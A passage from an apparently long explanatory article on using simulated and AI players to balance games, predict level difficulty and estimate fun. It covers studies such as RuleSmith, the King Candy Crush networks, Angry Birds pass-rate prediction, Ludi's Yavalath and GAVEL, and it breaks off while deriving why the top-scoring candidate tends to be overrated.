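He also applied simulation to game economies, the systems by which players gather and convert resources. He represented each economy as a network of points that create, store, convert or remove resources. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the quantities. In an example based on making torches in *Minecraft*, raising the coal needed per conversion from one unit to two changed how every stock of resources grew. This suggests why designers find these systems hard to balance by hand.

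In both levels and economies, the optimisers tended to avoid the random parts of the game, because this made balance more stable. Designers often include chance to keep a game varied, so the balance measure can improve while the game loses that variety. Rupp also found that some levels became balanced because the players did very little, since two players who never win have equal win rates.

### Tuning the rules with language models

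Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSmith*, used language models as the players and adjusted the rules instead of the map. In their two-sided strategy game, *CivMini*, the Empire has farmers who gather resources and soldiers who fight. The Nomads have cavalry that moves twice as fast but gains resources only by killing. A side wins by destroying the other's city, or on points after 16 turns.

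The system can change 12 numbers, including damage, health and the cost of new units, which gives about 19 billion possible sets of rules. It tries to minimise

L = |E − 0.5| + |N − 0.5| + 0.5D,

where E, N and D are the shares of matches that end in an Empire win, a Nomad win and a draw. A perfectly even game without draws scores 0. A game that one side always wins scores 1, and one that always ends in a draw scores 1.5, so this measure would not reward players for doing nothing.

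The system uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which rules to try. It builds a statistical model of the results so far, predicts L for untested rules, and picks a candidate that looks promising or informative. The language models then play 16 to 64 matches under those rules, with more matches for more promising candidates. A full run tries 100 candidates in about 3,500 matches.

With the researchers' initial settings, the Empire won every match. After tuning, it won 51 of 100. The rules from three further tuning runs stayed close to balanced in new matches, with the Empire winning between 49% and 53% in batches of 200 and 300. But rules that look balanced during tuning still need to be tested in new matches. In another run, which used a different method for picking candidates, the system chose the rules that had looked most balanced during tuning, and the Empire then won 288 of 500 new matches,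 or nearly 58%.

An even result is also weak evidence of fairness if one player is stronger than the other. Zeng and colleagues used a smaller and a larger version of the same model, InternVL3.5. In one run, the smaller model played the Empire and the larger one played the Nomads, and the Empire took 47% of the wins under the tuned rules. When the larger model played both sides under those rules, the Empire's share rose to 75%. The optimiser had compensated for the weaker player by giving its side an advantage.

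Rules tuned with the larger model on both sides did better, staying close to even when the smaller model played both sides and when two of Google's Gemini models did. This suggests that the balance is not specific to one model, though it doesn't show that people would get the same result. Mahlmann, Togelius and Yannakakis had earlier compared ways to evaluate strategy-game rules and found that the measures depended on the artificial player used.

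### Does beating a random player make a model a good stand-in?

Zeng and colleagues report that both versions of the model beat a random player in every match, from either side, and take this as support for using them in place of people. These results show that the models can play, but not how close either is to human strength, because both versions get the same perfect score even though one is clearly stronger.

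Matches against harder opponents reveal more about how well the models play. The models won 54% to 78% of matches against a simple script that attacks nearby enemies and otherwise advances. Three of the researchers then played 120 matches against the models without knowing which version they faced. They beat the smaller model in 55 of 60 matches and the larger one in 48 of 60.

The models' instructions also included a strategy guide on each turn. A simple program worked out recommended moves from the units' positions, and the guide told the model to copy them. The human players received only the rulebook. The guide may therefore explain some of the models' success against random play.

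A weak AI player can still be a useful stand-in for people if each side is as likely to win when the AI plays as when people play. Zeng and colleagues tested this too. Four of them played 60 matches among themselves under the tuned rules, and the Empire won 32 (53%). That is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the Empire's win rate runs from 41% to 65%, and it treats the matches as independent even though the same four people played them all.

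They also count the matches between people and models as evidence of balance, because the Empire won 45% of those against the smaller model and 43% of those against the larger one. But people played each side equally often and won most of their matches on both. If people had won every match, the Empire would have won exactly half, however unfair the rules were. Comparing how the same people did on each side is more informative. Against the larger model, they won 22 of 30 matches as the Empire and 26 of 30 as the Nomads, but 30 matches per side are too few to tell a real advantage from luck.

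## Can an artificial player predict how hard people will find a game?

In *Wordle*, players have six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and coloured letters show how close each guess came. Xiao and Yang (2024), in *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, ran a solver program on 529 *Wordle* puzzles. It solved them all in an average of 3.55 guesses, compared with 3.97 for human players. But the number of guesses it needed for a puzzle barely predicted how hard people found that puzzle. The correlation with the human averages was 0.075, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

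The solver keeps a list of possible words, removes those that the feedback rules out, and ranks guesses with likely letters higher. People can't recall the whole list and may never think of an unusual word, so they get stuck on different puzzles than the solver does.

Artificial players can also fail where people succeed. In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*, Roohi, Relas and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, a mobile game about popping groups of coloured bubbles. The agents rarely finished the later levels within the number of moves that people get.

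Researchers have tried to make artificial players fail more like people by training them on human moves, weakening them, and giving them goals other than winning.

### Ranking levels and predicting pass rates

Researchers need a measure of difficulty to compare artificial players with people. Roohi and colleagues used the pass rate, which they calculated from the number of attempts each player needed. A player who passes on the first attempt scores 1, one who passes on the third scores 1/3, and one who never passes scores 0. If a level had only those three players, its pass rate would be the average of their scores, 44%.

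An artificial player can put levels in the right order and still get their pass rates badly wrong. Here are invented results for two testers on three levels:

| Level | People | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 50% |

Tester A ranks the levels correctly but is wrong by an average of 40 percentage points. Tester B is wrong by an average of 15 points, but it ranks levels 2 and 3 in the wrong order. A designer who wants levels to get steadily harder would prefer A, while a designer who wants a particular pass rate would prefer B. Xiao and Yang argue that relative difficulty often matters most in development.

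However, it's easy to correct A's results by multiplying them by three. Researchers make such corrections with linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the artificial player's results that best matches the human pass rates. This only works if people have already played some of the levels, and it may fail on levels of a different kind.

### Copying recorded moves

The most direct way to make a program play like people is to train it on their moves. Philipp Eisen did this for *Candy Crush Saga*, a game in which players swap neighbouring candies to line up matching ones. For his thesis, *Simulating Human Game Play for Level Difficulty Estimation with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), he trained a neural network on board positions and the moves players made in them. Gudmundsson and colleagues at King extended the method in *Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning* (2018).

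Slides from King (2019) show the network's structure. The program first turns the board into more than 100 grids of ones and zeros, each marking where one feature appears, such as candies of a certain colour. The network then slides small filters over these grids to detect local patterns. It has eleven layers with 35 filters each, followed by a layer with 144 filters, one for each possible swap. (A nine-by-nine board has 72 pairs of horizontal neighbours and 72 pairs of vertical ones.) Averaging each of the 144 outputs over the board gives a score z for each swap, and the network converts the scores into probabilities:

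p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

During training, the penalty for each recorded move is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the move the player made. The penalty is 0.06 if p was 94% and 3.0 if p was 5%. Training adjusts the filters to reduce the average penalty over all recorded moves. The network can then play a new level many times, and a regression converts its success rate into a prediction of how hard people will find the level.

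Predicting individual moves well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of difficulty. A network that chose the same move as a person nine times in ten would match all 25 moves of a game only about 7% of the time, if its errors were independent. One different move can lead to positions that people rarely reach, where the network has few examples to learn from. Fragkedaki, Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of GAT and BERT for Human-Like Playtesting*, therefore use two tests at King. They check how often a network predicts a player's move, and how closely its results on whole levels follow players' success rates.

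A single network also blends together people who play differently. In *Improving Automatic Playtesting through Gameplay Simulation with Player Modeling Techniques*, Anghileri (2018) sorted *Candy Crush Saga* players into six groups by how their success rates varied across levels, and trained a separate network for each group. He also tried a single network that received information about the player, such as how many boosters they used. Both methods reduced the mean absolute error on new levels (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates) by 13%, compared with one network that simulated a single strategy. A reduction of that size would turn an error of 10 points into 8.7.

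Politowski and colleagues described the King method to 12 game developers. The developers were generally sceptical about automated agents, but they liked the idea and expected it to help with testing. However, few studios have as much data as King, whose *Candy Crush Saga* already had over three thousand levels and millions of daily players in 2018. A small studio with an unreleased game may have no recorded moves.

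### Weakening a strong player

A studio without recordings can build a capable artificial player and then handicap it. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes skill (how efficiently a player completes a task) from style (how the player engages with the game). A program may play unlike any person because it has a better memory, more computing power or faster reactions. The Electronic Arts team therefore trained its agents only on information that human players could get.

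One way to handicap an artificial player is to delay its reactions. In a game that runs at 60 frames per second, a program can imitate a reaction time of 200 milliseconds by acting on what was on the screen 12 frames earlier. Another way is to add random error to the timing of its button presses, so that they come slightly early or late. Liu and colleagues describe a learning agent for *Super Mario Bros.* with deliberately imprecise controls of this sort.

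Adding random errors to a program that always completes a level can give it a realistic pass rate. Suppose a level has 20 jumps, each requiring a button press within 50 milliseconds of the ideal moment, and the program's timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The program makes each jump 79% of the time and all 20 less than 1% of the time. If the designer doubles the margin to 100 milliseconds, the program makes each jump 98.8% of the time and completes the level 78% of the time.

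A third handicap is to limit the program's search, which mainly affects its planning. Jaffe proposed this for balance tests. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) proposes that people approach an unfamiliar game by imagining play quickly and without looking far ahead. The researchers built a model called the Intuitive Gamer on this principle and compared its moves with people's.

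Someone still has to decide how strong each handicap should be, and human players' results may not be enough to determine this. A program with poor timing and one with poor planning could have the same average pass rate on existing levels. If the next level has a complicated puzzle but no difficult jumps, the program with poor planning would fail it much more often.

Zhao and colleagues explain that Electronic Arts couldn't measure players' engagement before a game's release, so it relied on designers to interact with the agents and judge whether they produced the intended experience. The four case studies used methods including A* search, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Designers can recognise an opponent that reacts impossibly fast, but their approval doesn't measure how far a predicted pass rate is from the actual one.

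### Giving players different goals

People may also find a level hard because they are trying to do something other than finish it. *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics* (Holmgård, Green and colleagues, 2018) describes four artificial players, called personas, built for *MiniDungeons 2*, a game in which a hero crosses a dungeon containing monsters, potions, traps and treasure. Each persona has a different goal. The Runner's is to leave quickly, the Monster Killer's is to fight, the Treasure Collector's is to collect treasure, and the Completionist's is to collect or kill everything.

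Each persona has a utility function, a formula that scores how good a situation is for that player. For the Runner and the Treasure Collector, these are

Runner: U = P − 0.01 × M

Treasure Collector: U = 0.7 × T + 0.3 × P,

where P is how close the hero is to the exit, M is the number of moves so far, and T is the share of the treasure collected. Both lose 5 if the hero dies, which no amount of treasure can make up for.

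The key-and-door level shows how these formulas lead to different routes. This version has a treasure, T, in the bottom-right corner:

```
S . . # . E
. # . # . .
. # . D . .
. # . # . .
. # . # . .
. . K # . T
```

Suppose P is 1 at the exit. The direct route still takes 15 moves and gives the Runner 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Fetching the treasure on the way makes the route 21 moves long and lowers this to 0.79, so the Runner ignores the treasure. The Treasure Collector gets 0.3 for the direct route but 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 for the longer one. If a monster guards the corner, the level becomes more dangerous for the Treasure Collector but not for the Runner, so a tester built only to finish the level would miss the change.

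The personas choose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search. A player moving at random could wander a dungeon forever, so the program stops each simulation after ten random moves and scores the result with the persona's formula. Holmgård and colleagues also replaced the standard rule for choosing which branch to explore next, using an evolutionary algorithm to find a suitable rule for each persona.

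The team chose its personas using design experience and intuition, so the personas don't show how many real players share each goal. The overall pass rate depends on those proportions. If Runners pass a level 90% of the time and Treasure Collectors 50%, the overall rate is 78% when seven players in ten are Runners and the rest are Treasure Collectors, but 62% when only three in ten are Runners.

A persona can also be a written description. *MeepleLM* (2026) gives a language model a board game's rulebook and a persona, and the model writes the review that a player with that persona might leave. The researchers tested it on 207 games not in its training data, 34 of them released in 2024 or 2025. They compared its output with players' ratings, which reflect enjoyment more than difficulty.

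### Predicting pass rates in *Angry Birds Dream Blast*

Roohi and colleagues had pass rates from 95,266 people on 168 levels, so they could measure the error in their predictions. They trained a new agent on each level by reinforcement learning, which took an average of 60 hours per level, or 420 days of machine time in total. They then used a linear regression to combine 16 measurements of the agents' play, including how often the agents passed and how many moves they had left.

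The researchers repeatedly fitted the regression to four-fifths of the levels and tested it on the rest. Its predicted pass rates were off by 11 percentage points on average. An error of that size would put a level with a true pass rate of 50% at 39% or 61%. The predictions are accurate enough to detect that a level is much harder than intended, but not to fine-tune its difficulty.

They also predicted churn, which they defined as the share of players who try a level and then stop playing for at least a week. Difficulty alone doesn't determine churn, because the people who reach level 150 are not a random sample of those who started. The program therefore simulated 2,000 players who differed in skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. A simulated player passes a level if their skill, with some random variation, at least matches its difficulty. After a failure their skill rises slightly,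 but they quit if they have made more attempts than their persistence allows. They may also get bored and quit after passing. The program replaces those who quit with copies of those who stay, so the population becomes more persistent as the game goes on.

This reduced the average error in predicted churn from 0.87 to 0.61 percentage points, but it did not improve the predicted pass rates. When the researchers replaced the agents' estimates of difficulty with people's real pass rates, the mean squared error in predicted churn, which gives large errors more weight, fell by another 71%. The artificial player was the weaker part of the system, while the simple model of human persistence worked well.

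The agents were especially unhelpful on the hardest levels, because if an agent fails every time, you can't tell from its pass rate whether a level is hard or impossible. In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (2021), Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues combined the trained agents with Monte Carlo tree search. On the five hardest levels, the original agents had passed at most 0.6% of runs, while the new ones passed 15% to 60%.

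The team also found that some measurements predicted human results better when they came only from an agent's best runs. Combining both changes reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicted pass rates from about 14 points to 12. The original agents' pass rates already had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's, so they ordered the levels quite well, though they predicted exact rates poorly.

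*Estimating player completion rate in mobile puzzle games using reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a similar result for another puzzle game. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of moves in the longest of an agent's shortest 5% of runs. This measure could rank levels but did not directly give a completion rate. They also compared training methods and found that the most skilled agent was not the one whose results correlated best with people's.

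### Do language models struggle where people do?

A language model can play a new game from a description of the rules, without first training on it for 60 hours. It has also been trained on a great deal of human writing, including advice about games, so it might play more like a person than a search program does. Xiao and Yang tested this on the same *Wordle* puzzles. They had GPT-4 attempt each one 20 times and raised the limit to 12 guesses because some models usually failed with six.

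| Player | Average guesses | Correlation with people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Solver program | 3.55 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4, rules only | 7.79 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 6.80 | 0.435 |
| GPT-4, reasoning and strategy advice | 5.12 | 0.624 |
| People | 3.97 | |

GPT-4 played worse than people in every version, but it predicted which puzzles were hard much better than the solver did. The best version accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human averages (0.624 squared).

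The pair also used *Slay the Spire*, in which players fight enemies with a deck of cards. They had GPT-4 fight each boss 20 times and compared its remaining health with people's win rates. The correlation was 0.87 in the first act and 0.71 in the second. A program with hand-written expert rules finished with nearly as much health, but its correlations were only 0.74 and 0.48. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The reported significance levels match a sample of 60 fights per act, but each act has only three possible bosses, so those fights involve only three human win rates.

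Neither experiment predicts an actual pass rate. With cards of average strength, the models beat the *Slay the Spire* bosses less than 5% of the time, so Xiao and Yang gave them a stronger deck.

Models have improved greatly since then, and newer studies have compared them with people on a wider range of games. In *Game2Player* (2026), human players succeeded in 51.8% of tasks on one collection of games, PlayerBench, and 77.1% on another, GameWorld. A nine-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to play games succeeded in 15.0% and 29.4%. Both the people and the model did worse on PlayerBench, as did nearly all the other models tested on both collections. But the human success rate was 25 percentage points higher on GameWorld and the model's only 14 points higher, so adding a fixed number of points to the model's results would not reproduce the human ones.

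The researchers also sorted PlayerBench into tiers of difficulty, and people's results followed the same order. That is encouraging for ranking broad groups of tasks, but ranking individual levels within one game is much harder. Only 15 people took part, all playing for the first time.

More capable models won't necessarily predict difficulty better. Like the *Wordle* solver, they may play too well for their results to show what people find hard, and developers will then have to handicap them or find another measure.

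### New kinds of content

All of these methods need information from people to predict a pass rate. An imitation network needs recorded moves, a handicapped player needs suitable settings, and a set of personas needs to reflect the mix of real players. Even the *Angry Birds* model, whose agents learned to play without human examples, used human pass rates to fit its regression.

Developers can reuse this information for more levels of the same kind. Roohi and colleagues fitted their 2020 model to the game's earlier levels and tested it on the last fifth, where its predicted pass rates were typically off by about 10 points. Anghileri's new levels also came from a game that the networks had already been trained on. *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2024) found that combining data about groups of players with simulated play gave the best estimates. These results are useful to a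 studio that releases new levels every week, but they don't show that the methods would work for a new game, or even for an old game with a new rule.

Suppose the designer of the key-and-door level makes the key melt five moves after the player picks it up. The door is four moves away, so a single wrong step wastes the key. The shortest solution still takes 15 moves, and a search program would find it as reliably as before. A trained agent might fail thousands of times before it learned to reach the door in time, but its developers would normally measure its pass rate only after training. People might fail their first few attempts because they hadn't noticed that the key melts, then pass every time.

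A correction based on the old levels could make the prediction worse. If people's pass rate on those levels was usually 20 percentage points higher than the agent's, the regression would predict that people would do better than the agent on the new level too, even though they might do worse. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

An imitation network also has no input grid that represents a melting key. To avoid redesigning the network for each new feature, Fragkedaki and colleagues tested one design that reads the board somewhat like text and another that treats it as a set of connected pieces. These designs did better than the older type on challenging boards. But even a network that can represent a melting key has no examples of what people do with one.

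Language-model agents can start playing without human examples. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes an agent built at Riot Games that completes long objectives in a 3D role-playing game it has never seen, with no training or written walkthrough. The agent can also report bugs and turn successful runs into repeatable tests. To predict difficulty, an agent would have to struggle in the same places as people, which these tasks don't require.

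There is still little human data for testing difficulty predictions on unfamiliar games. Earle and colleagues compared search programs, trained game-playing agents and language models on PuzzleScript games, and also ran a small study with people. Some games had dozens of human plays, but one with five levels had only five plays. The researchers reported the average length of people's solutions, which doesn't show how many players gave up.

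A small amount of human testing can make up for part of the missing record. Utrecht University's *Puzzle Difficulty Estimation* describes a method in which playtesters judge a few puzzles from a game, and a program then predicts the difficulty of others from simple features, without using an artificial player. In three puzzle games, the predictions were off by roughly one point on a ten-point scale.

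Roohi and colleagues similarly recommend collecting new player data and refitting their model as a game adds levels. With about 96 people, a studio can estimate a level's first-attempt pass rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It could test several levels with the melting key this way, then refit the regression before using the artificial player on the rest.

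## Can a program measure whether a game is fun?

A studio can't count enjoyment the way it counts how many people pass a level, so it has to ask players for a rating or look for signs such as whether they come back. A proxy measure that doesn't need players usually starts from a theory of why people enjoy games.

### Learning to win

Koster's view that people enjoy mastering patterns suggests testing a game by having a program learn to play it and checking whether the program improves. Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried this in *An Experiment in Automatic Game Design* (2008), using simple grid games with rules generated by an evolutionary algorithm. They gave low scores to games that a player could win by acting at random, and high scores to games that a small neural network lost at first but learned to win. Schmidhuber had argued that curiosity rewards progress in learning, which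 would explain why people are bored both by what they fully understand and by what they can't make sense of.

A simple version of the measure is

learnability = win rate after training − win rate before training.

An empty corridor scores 0, because any player reaches the exit on the first try. A door with a secret code that changes every time also scores 0, because practice doesn't help. If a program's win rate on the level with the melting key rose from 5% to 90% with practice, that level would score 0.85.

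Some tedious games would score even higher. A game could consist of ten rooms in a row, each with three identical doors, two of which kill the player. A player choosing at random would survive all ten rooms about once in 59,000 attempts, but a program that records which doors were fatal would eventually survive every time, so the game would score almost 1.

### Rewarding skill

Training a new player for every game is slow. Comparing players that already differ in ability is quicker, and relies on the view that a good game lets a good player do better than a bad one. In *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, Nielsen, Barros and colleagues (2015) had six programs play simple arcade games. Three searched ahead, one looked only a single step ahead, one pressed buttons at random and one did nothing. The programs played 13 human-designed games, including versions of *Pac-Man* and *Centipede*,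 as well as 130 copies of those games with some rules altered at random and 400 games with entirely random rules.

The cleverer programs did far better than the weak ones on the designed games, but only slightly better on the random games. Doing nothing rarely won a designed game but worked fairly well in the random ones. Some random games produced much the same pattern of results as the designed ones, but when the researchers looked at them, most were too trivial and aimless to be entertaining. They concluded that the measure could at least separate "not-completely-bad" games from terrible ones.

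The counters game from earlier is an example of a dull game with a large skill gap. A perfect player always beats a random one when starting and wins 15 times in 16 when moving second, or about 97% overall. But once both players know to leave a multiple of three, whoever starts always wins.

### Comebacks and close finishes

People also enjoy a match that could go either way. To detect this, a program plays against itself and estimates after each move how likely each side is to win. Suppose White wins a match of eight moves, and its estimated chances after each move are 55%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 45%, 60%, 70% and 100%.

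The lead changed hands twice, out of seven opportunities, so the rate of lead changes is 2/7, or 0.29. Drama measures how far behind the eventual winner fell. White trailed after four of the moves, by 20, 40, 60 and 10 percentage points, for an average of 32.5. Uncertainty measures how close the match was to even. If v is White's chance of winning, one suitable formula is

u = 1 − |2v − 1|,

which is 1 for an even match and 0 for a decided one. Over the last four moves it averages 0.575. Had White led from the first move to the last, drama and lead changes would both be zero.

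All three numbers depend on the program's estimates, but people feel the drama only if they notice who is ahead. A strong program's estimates may show a match as decided long before either human player thinks it is. Uncertainty also doesn't have to come from good play. If a game ignored everything the players did and ended with a coin toss, its outcome would be as uncertain as possible until the toss.

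### Finding something new

Many games have no opponent and hardly any score, and people play them to explore. Khaleque, Cook and Gow (2024), in *Evaluating Environments Using Exploratory Agents*, built an agent to stand in for these players. It scores the directions it can see for features such as open space, rising ground, large objects and groups of objects, and heads in the direction that scores highest.

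The researchers combined several measures of the agent's journey into a score between 0 and 1. They included how much of the level it visited, how many objects it approached, how novel its surroundings were, and the entropy of its path. Entropy measures unpredictability:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

The Shannon entropy of an agent's time across four regions is 2 bits if it divides its time equally between them, and 1.36 bits if it spends 70% of its time in one region and 10% in each of the others.

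The agent could clearly distinguish five engaging levels from five unengaging ones, but these labels came from the researchers, not from players. They had made the levels with two generators that used the same 35 tiles, and they called a level engaging if it came from the one they had set to choose decorated and sloping tiles slightly more often. They had also designed the agent to seek out objects and high ground, so the result mainly confirms that the agent responds to what they had added. The researchers didn't test whether people would enjoy those levels more.

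For some measures, it isn't obvious whether a higher score indicates a more engaging level. Khaleque and colleagues treat approaching many objects as a sign of wanting to explore, yet they expected the agent to approach a larger share of the objects in the unengaging levels, where there was less to distract it. They also describe an earlier tool, PathOS, whose agents predict where players will go. Designers who tried it liked it, but told its developers that the agents behaved very differently from players.

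### How Ludi bred Yavalath

Cameron Browne took a less theoretical approach. His program Ludi, described in *Evolutionary Game Design* (Browne, 2012), invents two-player board games. He measured almost everything he could think of about games, then used people's preferences to decide which measurements to keep.

Browne began with 79 existing games. Volunteers played pairs of these games and chose the one they preferred from each pair, while Ludi played the same games against itself and recorded 57 measurements. These included drama, uncertainty, momentum and stability (Nathan, 2018, *Cameron Browne’s “Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games”*). Others recorded the type of goal, such as making a row or connecting two sides. Browne kept the 17 measurements that best matched the volunteers' preferences. "Puzzle quality", which measures how well a game's positions would work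 as puzzles, was also a good predictor, but it took too long to compute.

With 57 measurements and only 79 games, some measurements would seem related to enjoyment by chance. Even if none were, about three would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test. Browne therefore needed to test the measurements on games that hadn't been used to choose them, and Ludi could supply those games.

Ludi stores each game as a tree of rules, with branches for things like the board and the way to win. To breed two games, it swaps branches between them, so a child might have the hexagonal tiles of one parent and the board size of the other. It also makes random changes, which can turn a winning condition into a losing one. Ludi bred 1,389 valid games, played them against itself, and discarded those with serious flaws, which left 19. Some of the original volunteers played these against the program and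 again compared them in pairs.

Ludi and the volunteers both ranked a game called *Ndengrod* first. The volunteers ranked *Yavalath* second, and Ludi ranked it fourth. In *Yavalath*, players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first.

These two rules interact in a way that new players don't expect. Suppose White has two pieces in a line, then an empty space, then another piece. White threatens to fill the space and make four, so Black has to block there. But if blocking would give Black three in a row, Black loses whether or not he blocks. White can therefore use a series of threats to push Black into a position with no safe move. Browne never programmed this idea into Ludi. He reports that the game designer Dieter Stein had tried to make a similar game but hadn't found rules that worked.

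The Spanish company nestorgames published both games in 2009, selling *Ndengrod* under the name *Pentalath*. By 2012, *Yavalath* ranked 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games on BoardGameGeek, a website where players rate games. Browne gave these figures in a competition entry arguing that Ludi could match human designers. The publisher also advertised that a program had designed the games, which may have attracted players who were curious about computers. But people kept playing *Yavalath* after the novelty had worn off, and designers copied its central idea in at least six new games. The people who adapted *Ndengrod* for sale replaced Ludi's four-sided board with the hexagonal one from *Yavalath*, but later found that Ludi's board was better.

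Ludi is the best evidence here that a program can recognise fun, because its measurements were useful for games outside the original 79. But the evidence is limited because there were only 19 new games, all descended from the old ones, and the people who judged them had also helped choose the measurements.

### Adding a language model

Ludi changes rules without taking into account which ones go well together. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to make the changes instead. Its games are written in the game language of Ludii, Ludi's successor, which has been used to describe more than 1,000 board games. The researchers cut pieces of code out of 574 of these games and trained CodeLlama, a model that writes code, to fill the gaps. The trained model can vary a game by rewriting one piece of it. The researchers started from 14 games that were not used in training,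 because the model might have restored the missing pieces of games it had memorized.

At each of 500 steps, GAVEL picks three games from its collection and makes three variations of each. It sorts the variations by their features into a grid of 1,600 cells. A new game replaces an old one only if it falls in the same cell and scores higher, so a strange game doesn't have to beat a polished but conventional one to survive.

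Games that the system can't run fail immediately. Random players then play 100 matches of each remaining game, which fails if their win rates differ by more than 50 percentage points or if fewer than half of the positions offer a choice of moves. If a game passes, players using Monte Carlo tree search play ten matches, and GAVEL computes six measures between 0 and 1:

- how equal the two sides' win rates are
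- how many matches avoid a draw
- how many matches finish
- how often players have a choice of moves
- how much of the board they use
- how often a searching player beats a random one.

The final score is the harmonic mean,

F = 6 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₆),

which heavily penalises a single bad result. If five measures are perfect and the other is 0.01, the lowest value allowed, F is 0.06, while the ordinary average would be 0.84. The counters game would therefore do badly despite its large skill gap, since a skilled starting player always wins.

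Over three runs, GAVEL filled an average of 118 cells with games that passed the basic checks. The same language model filled 89 cells when it varied the starting games without the evolutionary search, and GPT-4o filled 85. But about nine in ten of GAVEL's successful games scored above 0.5, so people still had many candidates to choose between.

Experts familiar with the Ludii collection then tried the promising ones. They especially liked *YavaGo*, a descendant of *Yavalath* in which five in a row wins, four loses, and players can capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. They also found games with useless rules, such as dice that players never roll. Todd and colleagues describe their measures as minimal and far from sufficient to show that a game is interesting. They relied on the experts to judge that, and left a larger study with ordinary players for later.

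### Comparing fun scores with human ratings

In 2025, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* tested fun scores on a much larger set of human ratings. The study covered 121 grid games related to tic-tac-toe. Its 246 participants read the rules of these games and estimated how much fun each would be. The researchers predicted the ratings from simulated matches between Intuitive Gamers, the artificial players that look only one move ahead. The predictors were how balanced and decisive a game was, how much thinking helped compared with moving at random, and how long the game lasted, assuming that people prefer a moderate length.

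These features captured people's ratings well, though the ratings varied a lot from person to person. Simple features of the rules were less reliable. Many of the favourites used a ten-by-ten board, but so did many games that people rated below average. The highest-rated game used a five-by-five board, and a player who made three in a row lost.

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), Collins, Zhang and colleagues asked language models to rate the same games from 0 to 100. The models' ratings matched people's poorly when they answered immediately and better when they reasoned first, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people. The models almost always considered how challenging and strategic a game was, but varied in how often they considered other qualities. For example, Llama 3.1 mentioned balance in 48% of its explanations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in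 86%.

The researchers also asked how likely each player was to win. GPT-5's answers were closer than o3's to the results of perfect play, but further from people's answers. Newer models may imitate people better. But as with the *Wordle* solver, playing too well can be a drawback, because a beginner may enjoy a game that an expert would consider already decided.

An average can also hide disagreement. For at least one game, people's ratings formed two separate groups, so a middle score would have matched few of them. GPT-5 reproduced this pattern, but most models did not.

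None of these people had played the games they rated. A program that predicts their ratings may be able to predict which game someone would choose to try, but not whether they would want to play it again. People's expectations may also differ from what they create. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), people favoured games with few draws, but the games they invented ended in draws fairly often.

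One small study looked at people's experience during play. *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games* describes a system that designed fighting games to score well on a written measure of quality. The games still scored well when people played them, but the players didn't necessarily have the experience the researchers expected, so the measure predicted what would happen in the matches better than how people would feel about them.

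### Would a program recognise a new kind of fun?

Browne chose his measurements because they matched people's opinions of existing games. One objection is that such a measure will favour similar games and may reject a game for being original. *Yavalath* partly answers this, because Ludi ranked it highly even though its combination of rules was new. But *Yavalath* is about making rows of pieces, one of the oldest ideas in board games, so its ranking doesn't show that Ludi would have recognised an entirely new genre.

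The games that researchers left out are better evidence for the objection. Nielsen and colleagues excluded every existing game that none of their programs could play well, all of them puzzle games. If every program fails, even a clever puzzle has a skill gap of zero. GAVEL counts a match as a draw once each player has made 50 moves, so it penalises slow games. Todd and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes many games that might be interesting, but longer matches would have taken too much computing time.

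Simulations can't capture some kinds of fun. One participant in *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* invented a game in which a player must make four in a row and shout "Floofy" to win. A program could simulate making the row, but the fun probably comes from the shouting.

Defenders of these measures can reply that a program is useful if it saves people from playing hundreds of bad games, even if it can't identify the best one. Slides from a talk about Ludii take roughly this position, recommending checks that a game is fair, usually produces a winner and lasts a reasonable time. According to the slides, these checks quickly remove badly flawed rules but give little insight into how good a game is.

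The evidence better supports using a program to filter out bad games than to pick the best one. Nielsen and colleagues could identify terrible games but not entertaining ones, and GAVEL's experts still had to choose between games that had already scored well. Ludi ranked good games successfully, but within a narrow family and with help from human preferences.

Even the case for filtering is incomplete, because these studies tested the games that passed far more carefully than the ones that failed. Ludi rejected 1,370 games. Many were surely broken, but if one in fifty had been as enjoyable as the games it kept, Ludi would have rejected 27 good games and kept 19. To be 95% confident that Ludi rejected fewer good games than it kept, people would need to play about 200 randomly chosen rejects without finding a good one.

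## What happens when a generator is optimised against its tester?

A tester can mistakenly give a high score to a bad game. This matters more as a generator tries more candidates, because it keeps the one with the highest score, which may be one the tester has overrated.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose a tester's score for a level is the level's true quality plus an error. Both vary from level to level, with an average of 0. If they follow normal distributions and are independent, so that the tester is as likely to overrate a bad level as a good one, then

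expected quality = score × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error)),

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

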